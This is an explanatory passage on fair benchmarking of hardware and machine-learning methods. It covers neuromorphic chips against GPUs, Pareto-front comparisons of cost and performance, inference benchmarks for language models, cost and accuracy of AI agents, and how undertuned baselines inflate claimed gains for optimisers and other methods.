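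This correction made the effort unequal, because the team looked for a fault when the annealer did badly but left the heuristics at their default settings. Buchka and colleagues described the same habit among developers of bioinformatics methods. Shaglel and colleagues did publish the results from before and after the correction, so readers can see how much it mattered.

### One patch of cortex on many machines

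Neuromorphic chips offer an unusually long record of different machines doing the same task. In 2014, researchers published a model of the network beneath one square millimetre of the brain's cortex, with about 100,000 neurons and a billion connections. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, review the attempts to simulate it faster and with less energy. These are some of the results:

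| Year | System | Seconds needed per simulated second | Microjoules per signal across a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 CPU servers | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | One GPU | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | Two CPU servers | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2023 | One newer GPU | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 |

SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic system from the University of Manchester with thousands of small, low-power processor cores. In 2018 it was eight times slower than the CPU servers it was compared with. A year later, the same type of chip ran 2.5 times as fast as those servers had in 2018.

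Most of the improvement came from software. SpiNNaker's engineers had designed it for steps of 1 millisecond, but the cortex model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and the original software couldn't finish them in time. The new version split the work so that several cores could process spikes in parallel, and kept the cores better synchronised. The researchers also changed the model's starting conditions so that fewer neurons fired in the first step, because the system had to finish even the busiest step on time. They also doubled the number of boards. If that alone doubled the speed, the other changes made the simulation about ten times as fast.

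By 2022, CPU servers were ahead of SpiNNaker again. Both the chips and the software had changed, and Senk and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two on that gain. Running old versions of the software on new computers would have been one way to do so, but they found this difficult.

SpiNNaker's chips are also made with a much older manufacturing process, with 130-nanometre features compared with 7 nanometres for the 2022 CPUs. Senk and colleagues estimate that time should fall with the square of the feature size, because smaller features fit more transistors in the same area. By this rule, a SpiNNaker made with a modern process would beat all the recent CPUs and GPUs in the review. The rule is optimistic, because it gives a 35-fold gain from 130 to 22 nanometres, but according to the review, SpiNNaker's 22-nanometre successor should improve density and energy efficiency only about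 tenfold.

Every simulation has to reproduce the network's normal activity, but a program could pass this check even if it replaced the many different connection strengths with a few averages to save a lot of memory. A machine that relied on this shortcut could be useless for studying learning, in which individual connections change. Senk and colleagues therefore ask researchers to declare such simplifications.

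### One input at a time

Neuromorphic chips can also run neural networks for tasks such as recognising images. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (Vogginger, Rostami and colleagues, 2024) collected six comparisons with Nvidia GPUs, including these four. A speed below 1 means the neuromorphic chip was slower.

| Neuromorphic chip and task | GPU | GPU energy divided by chip energy | Chip speed compared with GPU |
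|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjic, classifying images | V100 | 39 | 76 |
| Loihi, finding regions in images | GeForce RTX 2080 | 3 | 0.011 |
| Loihi 2, processing video | Jetson Orin Nano | 150 | 2.8 |
| SpiNNaker2, modelling language | A100 | 18 | 0.117 |

The neuromorphic chips always used less energy, but two of the four were much slower. Loihi used a third of the GPU's energy but took about 90 times as long, so neither chip was better on both measures. Vogginger and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable in every case, but on the video task, which had the largest energy saving, the neuromorphic chip's error was 40% higher than the GPU's.

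All these figures are for a batch size of 1, meaning that the GPU handled one input at a time. A GPU has many arithmetic units, and a single input may leave most of them idle. Larger batches reduce the average time and energy per input on the GPU but leave them about the same on the neuromorphic chips.

Suppose a GPU takes 10 milliseconds for one image and 20 milliseconds for a batch of 32, and a neuromorphic chip takes 2 milliseconds for every image. With single images, the neuromorphic chip is five times as fast. With batches of 32, the GPU takes 0.625 milliseconds per image and is 3.2 times as fast as the neuromorphic chip.

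The right batch size depends on the purpose. A robot that has to react to each camera image can't wait for 31 more, so the single-image result is the relevant one. A data centre that receives thousands of requests per second can group them, and a test with a batch size of 1 would leave its GPUs largely unused. Vogginger and colleagues wanted to know whether neuromorphic chips could save energy in data centres, and for that purpose their ratios probably overstate the advantage. The ratios could also shrink if they included the power used by the ordinary processors that control a neuromorphic system, which the team recommends counting in future tests.

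## Comparing Pareto fronts of cost and performance

In the comparison of neuromorphic chips with GPUs, the winner depended on how many inputs the GPU handled at once. Most systems have settings like this that improve one measure but worsen another, so a test at one setting can misrepresent a system if its users would choose a different setting. Researchers can avoid this by measuring each system at several settings, called operating points, and comparing Pareto fronts instead of single results.

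### Building and comparing fronts

The tester chooses the measures and then tunes each system separately for every operating point, since the best code for one point may be poor for another. Next, the tester discards any point dominated by another from the same system. The remaining points form that system's front, which the tester compares with the other systems' fronts.

Suppose two imaginary chips run a language model for many users. A chip can serve a few users at a time and answer each one quickly, or serve many and produce more text in total. Speed per user and total output are both measured in tokens per second, and higher is better.

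| Speed for each user | Chip A, total output | Chip B, total output |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 50 | 600 | 500 |
| 100 | 200 | 300 |

The tester also tried a setting on chip A that gives each user 40 tokens per second and produces 500 per second in total. The 50-token setting beats it on both measures, so the tester dropped it.

These two fronts cross, so neither chip is better in general. Chip A is better for a service that needs 20 or 50 tokens per second for each user, and chip B is better for one that needs 100. The crossing lies somewhere between 50 and 100, and the tester would need more measurements to locate it. The crossing matters only if people want speeds on both sides of it. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, give the example of a GPU with four times the output of another at 5 tokens per second for each user, which is too slow for a chatbot, so the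 lead has little practical value.

A third chip, C, produces 400, 250 and 90 tokens per second at the same three speeds. Its front is nested inside A's, because A produces more at every speed. Anyone who cares only about these two measures should prefer A to C, however they weigh one against the other.

The size of the advantage can still vary a lot along nested fronts, so a single ratio can be a poor summary of it. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared two generations of Nvidia systems running the language model DeepSeek R1. The newer generation produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar at 40 tokens per second for each user, and 65 times as many at 116 tokens per second.

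### Choosing a measure of cost

In *Of Apples and Oranges*, Sadok, Panda and Sherry (2023) set out rules for comparing systems that can't run on the same hardware, such as a program that uses only a CPU and one that also uses an accelerator. They argue that researchers should report cost as well as performance, and propose three criteria for a measure of cost.

The measure of cost should give the same value for identical systems, no matter who measures them or when. Power in watts does this, but price doesn't, because large companies get discounts and land is cheaper in some places than in others. The measure should also be quantifiable, which excludes carbon footprint until people agree on how to calculate it. It should also cover every component that the systems need. A count of CPU cores leaves out any FPGA that a system uses. Power meets all three criteria, so Sadok and colleagues use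 it in their examples.

However, power can be a poor guide for a buyer. Chen and colleagues estimate that electricity and data-centre rent typically make up less than 20% of the total cost of owning an AI chip. They calculate that a chip that produces 20% fewer tokens per megawatt raises the total cost by less than 4%, so a small difference in purchase price could outweigh that increase. Sadok and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to use total cost publish their pricing model so that others can apply it to their own systems.

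Some substitutes for cost favour the seller. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) criticises a chart in which the AI company Mistral used the number of active parameters (those used to process each token) to represent cost. The chart made Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B look about as expensive as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

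Testers can also improve the measures shown on a chart by sacrificing one that the chart leaves out. Some techniques that make a language model faster also make its answers worse. Patel and colleagues therefore added a test of school mathematics to their speed benchmark. They admit that the test is easy, so it may miss small losses of quality.

### Bringing the baseline into range

A new system is often both faster and more expensive than the baseline, so neither dominates the other. Sadok and colleagues define a system's comparison region as all the designs that dominate it or that it dominates. If the baseline is outside this region, neither system is objectively better, but giving the baseline more hardware can sometimes bring it inside.

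Their first example is a firewall, a program that filters network traffic. On one CPU core, the baseline handles 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) and uses 50 watts. A version with a SmartNIC, a network card that has its own processor, handles 20 Gbps and uses 70 watts. The SmartNIC version is faster but uses more power, so neither is better on both measures. With a second core, the baseline handles 18 Gbps and uses 80 watts, so it is slower than the SmartNIC version and also uses more power.

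In the second example, the new firewall uses a programmable network switch and handles 100 Gbps at 200 watts. The baseline handles 35 Gbps at 100 watts and already uses every core in its server. Running the baseline on several servers would take a lot of work, so Sadok and colleagues allow the researchers to assume ideal scaling, where performance and power grow in proportion.

| System | Gbps | Watts |
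|---|---|---|
| Baseline as measured | 35 | 100 |
| Baseline scaled to the same power | 70 | 200 |
| Baseline scaled to the same performance | 100 | 286 |
| New firewall | 100 | 200 |

The new firewall dominates both scaled versions. Real servers would probably do worse than these versions, because dividing work among them adds overhead. Assuming ideal scaling therefore favors the baseline, and a new system that wins anyway should also beat a real scaled-up baseline. Researchers who scaled up the new system instead would be crediting it with performance it might never reach. Likewise, if the baseline wins only after ideal scaling, researchers would have to build the larger version to find out whether it is better.

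Sadok and colleagues warn that ideal scaling is generous to the baseline only if the baseline already makes full use of its machine. In their first example, scaling the one-core firewall's result in proportion would give 16 Gbps at 80 watts, but the real two-core firewall handles 18 Gbps. Part of a server's power use doesn't depend on how many cores are busy, so the second core adds more performance per watt than the first.

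The method also doesn't correct for a poorly tuned baseline. In the second example, the new firewall handles 0.5 Gbps per watt and the baseline 0.35. If better code made the baseline 43% faster at the same power, ideal scaling would bring it level with the new firewall. Tuning often produces much larger speedups, as it did for the CPU programs in the GPU studies. So although ideal scaling favors the baseline's hardware, the comparison can still understate how well the baseline would perform with better software.

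Some measures, such as response time, don't improve with more hardware. A system that responds in 5 microseconds at 100 watts is better than one that takes 10 microseconds at 300 watts. But if one system takes 5 microseconds at 200 watts and the other takes 8 microseconds at 100 watts, neither is better on both measures, and adding servers to the slower one won't make it respond faster. Sadok and colleagues advise researchers to report both measures in such cases and explain why the extra speed is worth the power.

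They also consider the objection that researchers rarely optimise their prototypes for cost, so a comparison that includes cost may make a prototype look worse than a finished product would. This is unequal tuning for cost. They answer that researchers will start to optimise for cost once they have to report it.

### Turning a front into a number

People who want to rank many systems may want one number for each. A common choice is the dominated hypervolume, which for two measures is the area between the front and a reference point that represents the worst acceptable performance. To calculate it for chip A with a reference point of zero on both measures, add up rectangles. A setting that gives each user 50 tokens per second also satisfies a user who needs only 30, so the best total output is 1,000 for any required speed up to 20, 600 from there to 50, and 200 from there to 100:

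20 × 1,000 + 30 × 600 + 50 × 200 = 48,000

The same calculation for chip B gives 44,000, so A ranks higher. But if users won't accept less than 30 tokens per second, the area to the left of 30 no longer counts, and B ranks higher, with 25,000 to A's 22,000. Changing the reference point can reverse the ranking only when the fronts cross, because a front that encloses another has at least as large a hypervolume from every reference point.

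Testing a system at more settings can also raise its hypervolume. If testers measure chip B at two more points and find a total output of 620 at 35 tokens per second and 400 at 80, its original score rises from 44,000 to 48,800 and overtakes A's, although neither chip has changed. A fair comparison needs a similar number of operating points for each system, spread over a similar range.

Partovi Nia, Ghaffari and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier for Performance Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks*, use relative efficiency instead. With one benefit *y*, such as accuracy, and one cost *x*, such as running time, the efficiency of system *i* is

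θᵢ = (*y*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ) / max(*y*/*x*)

The best ratio of benefit to cost therefore scores 1. With several costs, someone would have to decide how much each one counts. To avoid this, they use a method that Banker, Charnes and Cooper published in 1984. It looks for a weighted combination of all the systems that gives at least as much benefit as system *i* while using at most a fraction θ of each of its costs. In symbols, it finds the smallest θ for which there are weights λₖ ≥ 0 such that

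Σ λₖ*x*ₖ ≤ θ*x*ᵢ for every cost, and Σ λₖ*y*ₖ ≥ *y*ᵢ

A score of 0.7 means that such a combination could match the system's benefit with 70% of each of its costs.

Partovi Nia and colleagues applied this to 17 neural networks that classify images. The costs were running time on a data-centre GPU and on a phone processor, and they then added the cost of training. These are some of the scores, multiplied by 100:

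| Network | Running times only | Running times and training cost |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 100 | 100 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 87 | 100 |
| GoogleNet | 37 | 50 |
| ResNet50 | 35 | 37 |
| DualPathNet92 | 10 | 12 |

ShuffleNetV2 reaches the top score once training cost is included, because it takes few resources to train. Adding a cost can raise a system's score but can't lower it, since the combination of systems it is compared with must then meet one more condition, so with enough measures many systems look efficient.

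A system with a low score can still be on the Pareto front. Suppose one network is 70% accurate and takes 10 milliseconds, and another is 77% accurate and takes 20. Neither dominates the other, but the slower one scores only 55 out of 100 because it takes twice as long and is only a tenth more accurate. Someone who needs 77% accuracy still can't use the faster network. One version of the method requires the weights to add up to 1, which would automatically give the most accurate network a score of 100. The low scores of the large networks suggest that the published table comes from the version without this requirement.

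Results also vary from run to run. Partovi Nia and colleagues measured each network five times and fitted a normal distribution to the results. They then drew many sets of simulated results from these distributions and recalculated the scores for each set. DualPathNet92's score always stayed below 20, while the ranges for ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 overlapped so much that neither clearly ranks above the other. This accounts for random variation but not for unequal tuning, because a badly tuned network performs similarly badly in every run.

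### Accuracy and cost of AI agents

An AI agent's accuracy often rises if it makes more attempts, so its developer can raise its score by spending more. Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost for agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They compared three elaborate published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, with simple baselines. One baseline, "warming", asks the model again when its program fails a test, up to five times, and makes its answers more random each time. Another, "escalation", starts with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one after each failure.

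Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than a version of LDB that used GPT-3.5, and cost less than half as much. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had tested its new agent against these three retry strategies on HumanEval. The extra accuracy that developers credited to planning or reflection may have come simply from making more attempts. These models are now old and the problems are easy, and the researchers note that elaborate agents might do better on harder problems.

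They also drew their front as a chain of straight lines, because anyone can mix two agents by sending some tasks to each. If one agent costs $1 per task and solves 50% of tasks, and another costs $5 and solves 90%, sending half the tasks to each costs $3 per task on average and solves 70%. A third agent that costs $3 and solves 65% is therefore worse than this mix, although neither of the other agents dominates it alone.

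A straight line between two systems on a Pareto front can overstate the performance available at a given cost. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, point out that a user who mixes two systems needs both. Running costs average out, but someone has to pay in full for each system's training and software. When the chart includes such costs, the front should be a staircase instead of a sloping line.

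*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public ranking that plots accuracy against cost for many combinations of model and harness on several benchmarks. The ranking uses the most accurate run of each combination, so the best-of-*n* effect favours combinations with more runs. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed the ranking's data to test whether each step along a front, from one agent to the next more expensive one, reflected a reliable gain in accuracy.

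Their test uses the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to solve any such task, so the probability that one agent solves all *m* of them is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ. This is below the usual 5% threshold only when *m* is at least 6, so on a benchmark with *n* tasks, an accuracy gap smaller than 6/*n* can't be statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest detectable gap, percentage points | Steps too small to confirm |
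|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 2.0 | 0 of 4 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 3.6 | 7 of 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 48 | 12.5 | 3 of 4 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | 45 | 13.3 | 7 of 8 |

Across seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 steps along the Pareto fronts could be due to chance. On the software-repair tasks, for example, the most accurate run cost $170.78, and a run that cost $34.16 solved seven fewer of the 48 tasks. The data don't establish whether the more expensive agent is better or the two are equally good. The researchers could conclude that two runs differed by less than 10 points for only 4.8% of the pairs on this benchmark.

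The costs on such a chart can be wrong too. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from the recorded tokens and found that most published costs were close, but one run listed at $489.29 came to $41.76, apparently because the leaderboard's software had counted some tokens twice. Other runs looked five times too expensive because they used prices from before OpenAI cut the price of o3, which is the problem with prices that Sadok and colleagues described. Kapoor and colleagues accept changing prices for a buyer, who wants to know today's cost, but advise researchers comparing the models themselves to use a more stable measure, such as computation.

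### When software moves the front

InferenceMAX, later renamed InferenceX, is a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that measures how well AI chips run language models. For each chip, it varies the number of simultaneous requests and how the GPUs share the model, then plots the Pareto front of speed per user against total output per GPU. The first version repeated its tests every night because the software that runs the models changes much faster than the chips.

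In the first results, many fronts crossed. For document summarisation with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, AMD's MI355X chip was cheaper per token than Nvidia's B200 at speeds below 225 tokens per second per user, and more expensive at higher speeds.

A change of software can reverse the order of two Pareto fronts, even when one is better at every point. With vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, AMD's MI325X was cheaper per token than Nvidia's H200 at every speed. When Chen and colleagues ran the H200 with Nvidia's own program, TensorRT-LLM, the H200 was cheaper. The first result was a valid comparison of the two chips running vLLM, but it didn't show that AMD's hardware was better.

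Later results show that software can move a front substantially on the same chip. Patel and colleagues report that AMD's software almost doubled its chips' output on one version of DeepSeek R1 between December 2025 and January 2026, at the same speed for each user. Nvidia reports that better software also raised the B200's output at every point of its front after gpt-oss-120b was released in August 2025. The older H200 didn't improve on DeepSeek R1 in four months, which Patel and colleagues attribute to software that had brought it close to its theoretical limit from the start. A comparison in December would therefore have measured the H200 near its limit and AMD's chips at little more than half their January output.

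Rankings can change within days. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) announced a new version of the benchmark, AgentX, which tests chips on long coding sessions. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, an MI355X running the program SGLang initially matched a B200 running a different program, vLLM, on performance per dollar, when performance meant the total time to answer a request. After 21 August 2026, improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead. A B200 running SGLang had been ahead of the MI355X all along, so the tie existed only when the B200 ran the earlier vLLM.

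The results also depend on who tunes the systems. For the first version, Chen and colleagues asked AMD and Nvidia to submit settings close to those in their public documentation. This limits special tuning for the benchmark, but each company still decides how many engineers work on its software. The rules also didn't say whether a chip could do a warm-up run before the timing started. Nvidia included one for DeepSeek, but AMD hadn't realised it could do the same. Once AMD noticed, both companies agreed to ban warm-ups and lengthen the test, so that a slow start affects the result less.

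### Settings that nobody tried

SemiAnalysis' *Pareto frontier*, a short guide to its charts, claims that a front prevents poorly tuned points from distorting comparisons. This is true only if the tester also found a better setting for the same chip, which removes the poor point from the front, as happened with chip A's 40-token setting. If every setting the tester tried was poor, the front consists of poor points, and readers cannot tell this from the chart.

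For example, if a software update makes chip B 60% faster at every setting, its total output rises to 1,120, 800 and 480 tokens per second, and its front encloses chip A's. In that case, the fronts originally crossed because B's software was immature, and a buyer who chose A because of the crossing might regret the decision within months.

One response is to plot effort as another measure. Sadok and colleagues see programming complexity as a real cost of accelerators, but say that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure it, and recommend discussing it in words for now. Working hours, an obvious measure, fail the first of the three criteria because an expert may need a day for work that takes a newcomer a month.

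Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list human input, software, computing and development time among the resources that an account of AI progress should include. They plotted DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and its successors by playing strength, computation and human input, which they represented by the strength of the players each program had learned from. AlphaGo Zero dominated the first AlphaGo because it was stronger, used less computation and learned without human games. This measure of human input leaves out the engineers' work, though, and the published papers gave too little information to plot software or expert knowledge. Adding a measure also tends to put more systems on the front, so a chart that includes effort will show fewer clear winners.

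If tuning has a price, researchers can spread it over the tasks a system will do, as they can with the time spent tuning optimisation solvers. Kapoor and colleagues did this for agents that find documents to answer questions. They paid for a search for prompts and settings that would cut running costs without lowering accuracy. Compared with agents tuned by the standard method, running costs fell by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks. Partovi Nia and colleagues include training cost in their efficiency scores for a similar reason, but they don't spread it over the number of uses, so a network gets the same score whether it will run once or a billion times.

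Another response is to give each system the same search budget, for example 200 trials spread over the same ten operating points, and to publish the result as the front at that budget. Huang and colleagues came close to this by giving AI agents equal numbers of steps to optimise code, but they measured only speed. InferenceMAX sets no such limit on the companies that tune for it. *ParetoSaddler* (2026), which compares automatic ways of finding harnesses with good quality at low cost, doesn't give every method the same schedule, but it reports how many evaluations each one used. Readers can therefore see the differences in effort, though they can't tell what the fronts would look like with equal effort. An equal budget would still favour systems that improve quickly with tuning.

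Equal budgets can also waste money if the aim is only to choose an agent. Srinivasan and Menzies tested successive halving, which gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worse half and repeats the process with the rest. In a simulation with the recorded software-repair runs, it needed about $354 to reach an 80% success rate at choosing an affordable agent that the data couldn't distinguish from the best one, compared with $5,400 for testing every agent on every task. The simulation unrealistically assumed that the evaluator knew the cost of each test in advance. With a tight budget, the method can also drop an agent before testing it, so the scores of rejected agents are not a sound basis for comparing them.

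Comparing a front with a theoretical limit can reveal that it is undertuned, even without a record of the tuning effort. Large AI services often use separate groups of GPUs to read the user's input and to write the answer. Calculations by SemiAnalysis and AMD indicate that, for 4-bit calculations on the MI355X, this should work better than using the same GPUs for both. Patel and colleagues found that it was slower in practice at higher speeds per user, and blamed missing optimisations in AMD's software. In that range, the gap between AMD's front and Nvidia's therefore reflects unfinished software as well as any difference between the chips.

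## Undertuned baselines in machine-learning research

AMD's chips did worse than they could have in SemiAnalysis' tests because their software was unfinished. In machine-learning research, the undertuned side is usually the established method that a new one is meant to beat. Hyperparameters strongly affect how well both methods perform, so the result can depend on how thoroughly researchers tuned each one. When several teams revisited published comparisons and tuned the old method carefully, much of the reported progress disappeared.

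### Early re-tests

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three neural networks that predict the next word of a text. The LSTM dates from 1997, and the recurrent highway network and the NAS cell date from 2016. A computer program had selected the NAS cell from thousands of candidates. The same automatic program tuned all three networks, which took thousands of trials. The scores below are perplexities on a standard collection of news text, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

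| Network | Earlier published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues regard a gap of 1.0 as larger than chance would produce. The LSTM led by more on a second collection of text and roughly tied with the highway network on a third. The team can't rule out that their set-up suited LSTMs, but they think it more likely that the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it well. Some of the LSTM's gain also came from changes to the network around it rather than from its hyperparameters.

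Their results also show how much worse a baseline can score with settings tuned on other data. Earlier researchers had tuned on the first collection and reused the settings on the second, where an LSTM scored 76.3 (lower is better). The same design scored 65.9 when tuned on the second collection.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven variants of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images by training one network to fool another that tries to spot fakes. They tried 100 random settings of each variant on four image collections, then retrained the best setting 50 times from different random starting points. They concluded that most variants reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats the non-saturating GAN, a version from the 2014 paper that introduced GANs.

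Some of these results differ more than "similar" suggests. On pictures of celebrities, the best variant had an error score of 30.0 and the non-saturating GAN had 55.0. But on handwritten digits, the same variant was the worst of the seven, with 20.3 against the non-saturating GAN's 6.8. Another variant, WGAN, had a lower average error than the non-saturating GAN on all four collections, but the difference was clear on only two. The evidence against a single best variant is therefore stronger than the evidence that the choice of variant makes little difference.

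For recommender systems, which suggest products or articles to users, researchers retuned very simple baselines. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for this task, but could reproduce the results of only seven. They compared these seven with simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which recommends what similar users liked, and tried 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the seven often lost to at least one of these baselines. An extended version of the study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural networks.

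One of the networks, CMN, put the right article among its first five suggestions 80.7% of the time on a collection of scientific papers, compared with 82.3% for the best simple method. On a set of product reviews, CMN beat all the tuned personalized methods, but recommending the most popular products to everyone scored 54.3% against CMN's 42.0%. The paper that introduced CMN had not included that baseline.

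This re-test kept the neural networks' published settings and retuned only the simple methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues consider this appropriate because they used the same data, code and scoring as the original papers. A better search for settings might still have put some of the networks back in front. But the papers had claimed an advance over existing methods, and even a tie with nearest neighbours undermines that claim.

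### What an optimiser does

Optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training, show most clearly how the search for settings can decide a comparison. At each step, training software computes the gradient, which tells how the model's error would change if each weight increased slightly. The optimiser uses the gradient to decide how far to move each weight. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes a weight *w* with gradient *g* by the rule

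*w* ← *w* − η*g*

where η is the learning rate. A variant called momentum also repeats part of the previous step, which smooths out noise. Adam, a popular alternative, uses

*w* ← *w* − η*m* / (√*v* + ε)

where *m* is a running average of recent gradients, *v* is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Giving every optimiser the same learning rate can make a comparison unfair, because η means something different in each formula. Suppose η is 0.1 and a weight's gradient stays at 0.01. SGD moves the weight by 0.001 per step. Adam divides *m* by √*v*, which are both about 0.01, so it moves the weight by about 0.1, a hundred times as far. If the gradient were 10 instead, SGD would move the weight by 1 and Adam still by about 0.1. A learning rate that suits one of them could make the other move too slowly or overshoot.

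Searching the same range of learning rates for two optimisers can also leave one undertuned. If the range is 0.01 to 1 and Adam works best at 0.001, no search within it will find Adam's best setting. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, therefore chose a separate range for each optimiser after preliminary experiments and checked that the best values did not lie at the edge of the range.

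### How the search space decides the winner

Choi and colleagues start from the fact that some optimisers include others as special cases. Momentum with its extra term set to zero is SGD, so perfectly tuned momentum can never do worse than perfectly tuned SGD. Adam can also imitate momentum when ε is very large, because √*v* then hardly matters and the step is approximately η*m*/ε, a momentum step with a rescaled learning rate. Perfectly tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum.

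Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that the optimiser Adam made more errors than SGD on new data. They had tuned the learning rate and the schedule for lowering it during training, but left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Choi and colleagues reproduced the result using the original code for an image-recognition network. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimisers in the test had nearly the same error.

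In *DeepOBS*, Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019) introduced a set of standard tasks for testing optimisers and tuned only the learning rate. Tuning only the learning rate, Choi and colleagues found that Adam did worse than momentum on an image task and slightly worse than SGD on a model trained on *War and Peace*. When they kept the same algorithms and tasks but tuned every setting, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD on both tasks, as the mathematics predicts.

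Most studies leave Adam's ε at its usual value of 0.00000001, but changing it can matter a great deal. Across four tasks in one study, the best values of ε for Adam and its relatives spanned ten orders of magnitude, and the study's best result on a well-known image test used ε = 9,475. The choice of optimiser still mattered on some tasks after full tuning. One language model needed only 60% as many steps with Adam as with momentum to reach a target error, but on another task all the optimisers performed about equally well.

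Choi and colleagues used up to 100 tuning trials per optimiser, though fewer than 20 would often have been enough. But those trials searched ranges that earlier experiments had already narrowed, and the team says it can't easily quantify the work that went into choosing them.

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) object to comparisons that adjust hyperparameter ranges for each data set, because someone with a new problem doesn't know the right ranges. They propose treating an optimiser as its update rule together with a fixed probability distribution from which users draw settings. They then use the formula from Dodge and colleagues to compute the expected best result for each number of trials.

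On nine tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most likely to give the best result at every tuning budget. On classification tasks, it also beat tuning all of Adam's settings, on average, for budgets of up to 16 trials. The versions of SGD were about 20% worse than Adam with only its learning rate tuned at small budgets, and about 10% worse at large ones. Fully tuned Adam kept improving as the budget grew and came within 2% to 3% of Adam with only its learning rate tuned.

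The two teams disagree less than they seem to, because they ask different questions. Choi and colleagues mostly ask which optimiser performs better when fully tuned, and Teja S and colleagues ask which performs better on a limited tuning budget without expert help. Fully tuned Adam can't do worse than Adam with three of its four settings fixed, but with 16 random trials a user is more likely to find a good value for one setting than a good combination of four.

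### Claimed speedups in training language models

Since about 2023, researchers have proposed many optimisers for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model. The usual baseline is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Developers claimed that most of the new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, and that one was 3 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them against a carefully tuned AdamW.

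Several papers that claimed a new optimiser was twice as fast as AdamW had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW nearly twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser that is twice as fast as the untuned AdamW may therefore be no faster than the tuned version.

Wen and colleagues tuned all the optimisers in three stages:

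1. On models of up to about 500 million parameters, they changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a list and kept the best if it lowered the error by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. For AdamW they tuned eight settings, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, which is the amount of text the model reads per step.
2. They identified the settings whose best value shifts with the size of the model or the amount of text, and tuned only those in six further experiments.
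3. They fitted a formula to the best values, *h* = α*N*^(−*A*)*D*^(−*B*) + β, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text, and used it to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

The researchers measured speed by how much training text an optimiser needed to reach a given error. If a new optimiser reaches that error with 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

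| Parameters in the model | Speedup of the best optimisers over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | up to 1.4 |
| 300 and 520 million | about 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |

The fastest optimisers on the smaller models, such as Muon and Soap, use matrix multiplication to transform the update to a layer's whole table of weights, whereas AdamW scales each weight's update separately. With a good implementation, this adds less than 10% to the computation per step. At 1.2 billion parameters, the extra time could cancel most of the benefit of needing less training text. The largest models trained with Muon also did no better than AdamW's on ten language tests, averaging 66.98 points against 67.15.

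Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. This supports the view that weak baselines caused much of the exaggeration in other claims. But tuning the baseline was not always enough. The inventors of another optimiser, Sophia, had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with proper shuffling. Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

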